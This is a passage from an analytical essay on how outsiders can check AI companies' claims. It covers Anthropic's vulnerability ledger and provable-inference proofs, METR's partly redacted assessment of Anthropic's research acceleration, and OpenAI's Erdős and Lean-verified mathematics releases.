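Readers should wait less time for such evidence in future. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual 90-day wait before publication to 30 days for high and critical vulnerabilities and 45 days for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. However, maintainers will have less time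 to write fixes before attackers can read the details.

### The ledger in November 2026

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of vulnerabilities found by its models, with a ledger of hash commitments. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it has reported the bug, and names the program only when the waiting period ends. A withdrawn entry keeps its hash and is marked as withdrawn. This prevents someone from committing to many predictions and later mentioning only the correct ones.

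These were the counts on 2 November:

| Stage | Count | Whose judgement it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six security firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2%) | The same firms |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862, Anthropic alone for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers who replied |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers who released a fix |
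| Public identifiers | 733 | Maintainers and the bodies that issue identifiers |

The firms' reviews alone establish only 6,009 real vulnerabilities. Applying the 94.2% rate to all the candidates would give almost 36,000, but the reviewed findings are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes bugs that look high or critical in severity. Those bugs may be better documented than the rest, or more often exaggerated, so it is hard to tell which way the sample is biased. If half of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, the total would be about 22,000.

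The "valid" category also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that rarely runs. The firms are external, but Anthropic pays them and chooses what they review. Maintainers are more independent, and a patch is good evidence that they took a report seriously. Their count of 629 patches is low partly because fixes take time.

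The 5,087 disclosures are listed on the dashboard as "vulnerabilities", but Anthropic sent 63% of them to maintainers without an outside check and warns that these may include false positives. In some cases, the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In April, Anthropic had said that contractors would check every report before it was sent.

The 733 identifiers consist of 230 entries in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 503 advisories on the software platform GitHub. They also do not match bugs one to one, because a bug can have both. One flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE numbers, and one GitHub advisory covers three FreeRDP flaws.

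Earlier copies of the counts show how the programme grew:

| | Late May | Late August to early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Share judged valid | 90.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched | 75 | 421 | 629 |

The last rise in the share of reviewed findings judged valid, from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November, does not simply show that the newer findings were better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, which leaves 432 rejected. By November the total rejected had fallen to 367. New reviews can't reduce that total, so at least 65 rejected findings must have changed category or left the count. The firms may have reconsidered some of them, or Anthropic may have merged duplicates. Either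 would be reasonable.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger in September for the security company VulnCheck and found more inconsistencies. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. EconoTimes reported that by November the dashboard showed 629 and the ledger 217. The ledger may not mark a finding as fixed until its details are public, but a reader who relied on it in November would have found only about a third as many fixes as the dashboard showed.

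Garrity doubted the 91.4% rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is misleading because most fixes were still to come. The 245 withdrawn findings were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is consistent with a validity rate of 91.4%. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, though some may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

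Mythos Preview reported five findings in the data-transfer program curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that three were false positives, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that results for one project can fall far below the overall rate of 94.2%.

Anthropic states that the ledger's "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the date on which it computed or published the hash. An outsider can therefore confirm only that an entry existed when someone first saw or archived it. Garrity found that by early September Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, on 22 May and about a week before his article, so an entry dated June could have appeared three months later. If Anthropic had sent each hash to a timestamp authority on the day it was made, readers would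 not have to trust its records for the dates.

Delay also makes it harder to establish who found a bug first. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A hash published before the fix would prove that Anthropic already had a description of the bug, but a date added to the ledger afterwards would not.

Even with these problems, the November figures support part of the April claim. Claude models have found thousands of real vulnerabilities, and outside firms have rated at least 1,411 of them high or critical. But the dashboard combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models and includes bugs found after April, so it cannot show how many serious vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found by launch day.

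### Proving which model produced an output

A hash can show that the text of a bug report hasn't changed, but not whether Mythos Preview, another model or a person wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company prove that a response came from running a particular model.

FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly. Someone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing the private data that went into it. For a language model, the procedure is roughly this:

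1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. A user sends a prompt, and the company runs the model.
3. The company returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt.
4. The user's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

If the company had secretly used a cheaper model, the check would fail. This would help with several problems in testing. For example, the UK institute could record the commitment for the checkpoint it tested, and Anthropic's partners could then verify whether they had received that checkpoint. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same argument for auditors, who need to know whether a company has modified a model since outsiders evaluated it.

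The main practical obstacle is computing overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the system produced proofs for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor. That is fast enough for spot checks, but proving every answer a popular chatbot gives would take too much computation. Secure chips that sign a record of the program they ran add less overhead, but users then have to trust the chip's maker.

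Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, and the run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50. If the same overhead applied to Mythos Preview, proving that one run would cost up to about $4,750, and proving the whole search up to $1.9 million. A company would be tempted to prove only the successful run, which would show readers that the model had written the report but not how many attempts had failed.

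The proof also covers only the model's calculations. It would not show who wrote the prompt, whether a person had pointed the model to the right file, or whether its tools had returned accurate results. The proof would be valid even if the model's bug report were false, so someone would still have to run the program to confirm that the flaw exists.

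## METR at Anthropic: an outside verdict on redacted evidence

Hash commitments suit evidence that a company will eventually publish. Other evidence may stay secret indefinitely because it would help competitors, but a company can still let an outsider examine it and publish a verdict. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let the nonprofit METR examine data on how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

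### Eleven weeks at the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results.

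METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR.

Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether the best evidence had been removed from a report.

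METR's earlier disclosures show that such a statement can reach either conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March, the public version omitted only five passages that METR had read.

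METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. It analysed scores that Anthropic had measured, so its assessment is not an outside test like Vals AI's benchmark runs. METR could find a faulty argument or an unfair comparison, but if Anthropic's test logs were wrong, METR's estimate would probably be wrong too.

### The estimate and its range

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale designed by Epoch AI that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years.

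| What METR reported | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the analysis, for example by assuming a different spread of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative analyses fit the data about equally well.

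These assumptions matter because an index of ability has no natural unit. Suppose models gained 10 points in the year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. The second figure depends on the difficulty of the tasks that only the newest models can solve. If those tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, the same results might amount to 11 points, and the acceleration would fall from a factor of 1.9 to 1.1. The problem gets worse as models approach the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, because fewer tasks can then separate the newest models.

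METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Anthropic's tests have produced low scores before, as with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which did much better when METR ran it. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

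Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be read that way. Adding the unreleased models also raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Nobody outside the company can run those models, so this part of the case depends on Anthropic's measurements.

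METR's team did not all agree on the overall judgement, and some accounts made it look more precise than it was. Mowshowitz called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR had said only that such figures would not surprise it. Chan and Huamani described the pace as twice that of "a year earlier", but METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. These errors don't change the main message, but either could matter to a forecasting question.

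### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

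METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different possibility, which is that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing for experiments. A company whose staff can suddenly test many more ideas has good reason to do so. Tadepalli uses this equation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

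If AI multiplies effective labour by some factor and Anthropic increases research compute by the same factor, the exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of the extra software progress. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it useful, AI arguably deserves some credit for that too. But outsiders also lack the facts to judge. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, so Cotra's favourable reading of the assessment is not a second confirmation.

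### What Anthropic removed and why

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing). METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

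Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would hurt Anthropic's business and help rival labs speed up.

The cuts fit that explanation fairly well. A competitor would want to know which methods were working at Anthropic and what was holding it back. Anthropic also left in METR's comparison of the company's public and private statements about the speed-up, which it would have had reason to remove if it had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. This does not rule out a self-serving cut elsewhere.

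Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR stated that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. Even if that is true, it is no reason to raise METR's estimate of "about twice", because METR had already considered the hidden evidence in making it.

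### The public and private August reports

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

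METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators Anthropic tracked. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". If the 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, about what the 95% interval on METR's own index estimate implies, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be 46%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would expect from the words "not yet".

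The public statement was defensible as a best guess and may even have been correct. The overall pace can double even if AI contributes less than a factor of two, as the calculation from METR's 80% shows. Anthropic's fault was telling the public only which side of the threshold it was on, while telling METR how close it was to the other side.

That threshold matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, has a category for dramatically accelerated progress. The category applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible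 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's May review and the staff survey

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the available tests to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

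METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help rule out a dangerous capability level, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

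Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic did not question the 11 who gave the reassuring answer, so any misunderstanding among them would have gone uncorrected.

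One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but Anthropic then reported that none of them believed it did. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. It published its original review alongside an updated version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate a whole field of research. The summary "METR agrees with Anthropic" would therefore omit the more useful finding, that METR accepted the conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it.

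Anthropic could veto publication of this review, a power METR wanted to remove from later agreements. A secret veto would make favourable reviews almost worthless, because readers would never see the unfavourable ones. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic did not block the review or redact anything in it.

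### Employees' estimates of their own speed

METR's doubts about staff surveys also apply to the most striking number in its November assessment. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

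The meaning of "12 times faster" is also unclear. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a strict interpretation of that claim, in which the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain of that kind very unlikely. An employee answering a poll may instead be thinking only of the coding that AI now does in minutes.

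Cotra shows that a large gain for individuals can coexist with a much smaller gain for the company. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Better methods require labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

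Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise by a factor of roughly four to nine to double the pace of overall progress, and by about ten as researchers use up the easier ideas. That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement cannot confirm METR's estimate, because the calculation assumes that the pace has doubled. If the index with all developers' models is right and progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same half-and-half assumptions require labour to rise by a factor of just over three.

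### What the verdict is worth without the evidence

Hardwig's account of trust closely fits this situation. Readers have no direct evidence for the redacted findings, but they have some reason to think that METR does. How much they should believe METR depends on how often it would reach the same verdict if that verdict were wrong.

Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace has risen by at least half. Suppose also that METR would report "about twice" in 70% of cases where this is true and 15% of cases where it is false. That report would have a likelihood ratio of 4.7 and raise the reader's estimate to 76%.

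If the evidence had been published, outside critics might have exposed, say, half of METR's wrong verdicts within a month. A verdict that survived the month would then have a likelihood ratio of 9.3, and the reader could be 86% sure that it was right. With the evidence hidden, the reader can infer much less from a month without a refutation. Tadepalli could use a general equation to challenge AI's share of the acceleration, but no outside critic could check METR's reading of Anthropic's training data.

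The verdict is good evidence that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has increased, because nearly every version of the public analysis shows an increase. The factor of two is less certain, and the 80% is a subjective guess whose basis readers cannot see. Neither figure measures progress on open-ended work, which METR said its evidence could not settle.

METR depends on companies for access, and it noted that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and office space. One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

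These ties could soften METR's language, but it is less clear whether they would raise or lower its estimate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was speeding up. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and a high figure would bring the company closer to its own safety threshold. METR's record also offers some reassurance, because its critical review in May did not stop Anthropic from granting it wider access in August, although one case cannot show that harsher criticism would not endanger that access.

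Selective redaction threatens the published argument more than the verdict, because METR examined the evidence before Anthropic made its cuts and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. Selection before the review is more worrying, since METR cannot correct for records it never received. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, but it disclosed the change, so readers at least know not to assume that it verified the split.

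METR's own mistakes are the hardest problem. Review by colleagues catches some, but colleagues share methods and assumptions. A second organisation with the same access could repeat the analysis without making the data public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would let people Anthropic had not chosen read it, though few members of Congress could check the statistics without expert help.

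### When a false statement can bring a penalty

In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

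A securities filing deserves more weight than a blog post because the company can be sued over errors in it. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An ordinary announcement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 30% belief in a claim to 56%. If the threat of lawsuits cut the number of false claims that companies announce from 30 in 100 to 10 in 100, the ratio would be 9, and a filing would raise the same 30% belief to 79%.

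The law does not make every statement equally credible, however. A company that warns investors about a risk that never arrives is much less likely to be sued than one that leaves out a risk that does. Including "may imminently meet" therefore carried little legal risk. The phrase suggests that Anthropic did not privately think the threshold was remote, but gives little indication of how close it was. The amended statement is firmer, though an honest forecast is not a false statement just because it turns out wrong. It also does not independently confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic and METR relied on much of the same internal data.

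California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to safety reports. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how the developers manage those risks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". For large developers, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The prohibition doesn't cover inflated benchmark scores unrelated to catastrophic risk.

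SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could compare the two versions. METR negotiated a similar right to describe redactions in its own reports, but a developer that disliked the terms could decline to invite METR back.

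Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. These developers will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting outside reviewers, but if they can choose and replace their auditors, the auditors will still have a reason to avoid offending them.

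## OpenAI's mathematics claims: one retraction and 722 manuscripts

Anthropic's redactions left readers to trust METR's judgement. Mathematics seldom requires that kind of trust, because anyone who can follow a proof can check it. But the claim that an AI system has solved an open problem also implies that nobody had solved it before and that the system did the work. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted a claim of this kind that was wrong about earlier solutions, and he later deleted it. A year later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

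### Ten problems "listed as open"

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős. He started it in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Sherwood News' *openai claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reports that the site held 1,103 problems by October 2025.

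eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a true claim became a false one in three steps. An early post credited GPT-5 with discovering that someone had solved Erdős problem 339 twenty years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that all had been open for decades.

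Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers containing solutions he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

Sellke correctly described the problems as "listed as open", since Bloom's list gave them that status. Weil called them "previously unsolved", which the list could not establish because one person cannot know everything published on 1,103 problems. The phrase "found solutions" made this mistake easier to make, since it can mean either finding an existing proof or devising a new one. Opening the papers GPT-5 had found, or asking Bloom, would have exposed the error before Weil posted.

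Some of the criticism was also exaggerated. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had found references, and it was Weil who presented them as new solutions. The search was still useful because it found papers that the list's maintainer had missed.

The deletion also left the exact wording of Weil's post uncertain. His last sentence begins "They have all been open" in eWeek's version and "These have all been open" in Sherwood News'. The difference is harmless, but only a saved copy of the post could show which version is correct.

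### The October 2026 release

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were proving new theorems. The company published ten results from an internal version of Astra around the start of August. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript addresses whether five colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

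*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and special cases of another 27% (about 100).

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. Successful manuscripts that share a construction are likewise not independent evidence of the model's skill.

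One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned the algebraicity of Weil classes, a difficult question in geometry on which people have also made mistakes. Terasoma (2002), in *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, withdrew a paper ten days after posting it and asked readers to "please forget our result!!" By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, notes that OpenAI had warned in the repository's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". None of the three withdrawn papers had a proof in Lean.

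### What Lean checks

In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

This makes a Lean proof far stronger evidence than an announcement. If a reader gives a surprising theorem a 5% chance of being true, a press release with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to only 14%. If the company can produce a Lean proof for half of the true theorems it announces, and a fault in Lean would let through a proof of a false one in 1 case in 10,000, then a Lean proof has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. That raises the chance from 5% to 99.6%. The company's financial interest hardly matters, because it can't make Lean accept an invalid step.

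Faults in Lean do occur. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, mentions a recent soundness bug, meaning a fault that could let a false proof through. Code from an untrusted author could also interfere with the way Lean reads the theorem. For such cases the developers of Lean recommend a tool called comparator, which they describe in the reference manual as the "gold standard". The instructions on Reservoir, Lean's catalogue of software packages, amount to this procedure:

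1. A person the reader trusts writes or inspects a file that contains only the statement of the theorem.
2. The author supplies a separate file with the proof.
3. The user lists the permitted axioms, usually three standard ones, so that the author cannot simply assume the result.
4. Comparator tests whether the second file proves exactly the statement in the first from those axioms alone.
5. If the user wishes, a second kernel, written separately, repeats the check. A false proof would then have to get past both.

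Anyone can do this in principle, but large proofs need large computers. Xena's author ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check on the company's own machine involves some trust in the company, though anyone with similar hardware could repeat it.

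### What people still have to check

A Lean proof establishes the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. In a careless version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 disproves this version.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be at least 3 and also less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions.

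Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if the theorem says only that every simple group is on the list, a definition that wrongly added a group would not make the proof fail.

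Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's release proves less than the manuscript it accompanies. Manuscript 194 contains a claimed full proof by OpenAI's model of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Xena found that the accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, believes the same is true of the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside a title could easily assume that it did.

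Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. A Lean proof of Erdős problem 339 would have passed in October 2025, even though the result had been known for twenty years. Someone still has to search the literature and ask specialists.

Assigning credit requires the same search, because a new theorem can rest on somebody else's idea. In August, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its treatment of earlier work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio wanted the company to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. A correct proof does not refute this complaint, because a paper can be correct and still fail to credit the person who supplied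 its main idea.

### Why the share with formal proofs is 45% or 42%

Xena reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own figure as about 42%.

| Share | Count | Denominator | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (Xena) | About 325 | 722 manuscripts | Any Lean code |
| 42% (OpenAI, in Signal Desk) | 300 | 719 manuscripts | A formal proof of the main result |
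| 87% (from Xena's counts) | About 252 | 290 theorems with Lean code | Code that states the paper's main theorem |

The denominators of the 45% and 42% figures differ only by the three withdrawn papers, which changes the result by less than 0.2 points. The rest of the gap comes from the numerators. Xena counted papers with any code, while OpenAI counted main results it had formalised. OpenAI had also promised to keep adding formal proofs, so Xena's November count may include some that did not exist in early October.

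Leech and colleagues give the 42% directly after discussing the 372 problems. A reader who applied it to those problems would get 156 formal proofs instead of 300.

The 87% comes from Xena's finding that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main theorem. The 290 cannot be the number of papers if about 325 papers have code. If it is the number of problems, then about 252 of the 372 problems, or 68%, have code for a main result. That would be possible because OpenAI often wrote several papers on one problem and may have formalised only some of them.

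These counts do not show that every formal statement matches its paper. On 12 November Xena's author wrote that nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

### Whether the theorems are true and the model proved them

The headline "AI solves hundreds of open problems" combines three claims that need different evidence: that the theorems are true, that the model proved them, and that the model can do this reliably.

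If a theorem has a Lean proof and its formal statement is correct, the public evidence is enough to establish that it is true. Experts have to check the roughly 400 papers without code by reading them in the usual way. Three of these papers have been withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is a minimum because few people could have read a long research paper in the first day.

A Lean file contains no evidence of who wrote it. As with Claude Mythos Preview's security findings, outsiders could not run the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. "Most" became "almost all" in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

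Even so, it is hard to doubt that an AI system produced the mathematics, because no company could easily hire enough specialists to write 722 research papers in secret. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that two public models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They had the advantage of attempting a problem known to be solvable, but their success makes OpenAI's account more believable.

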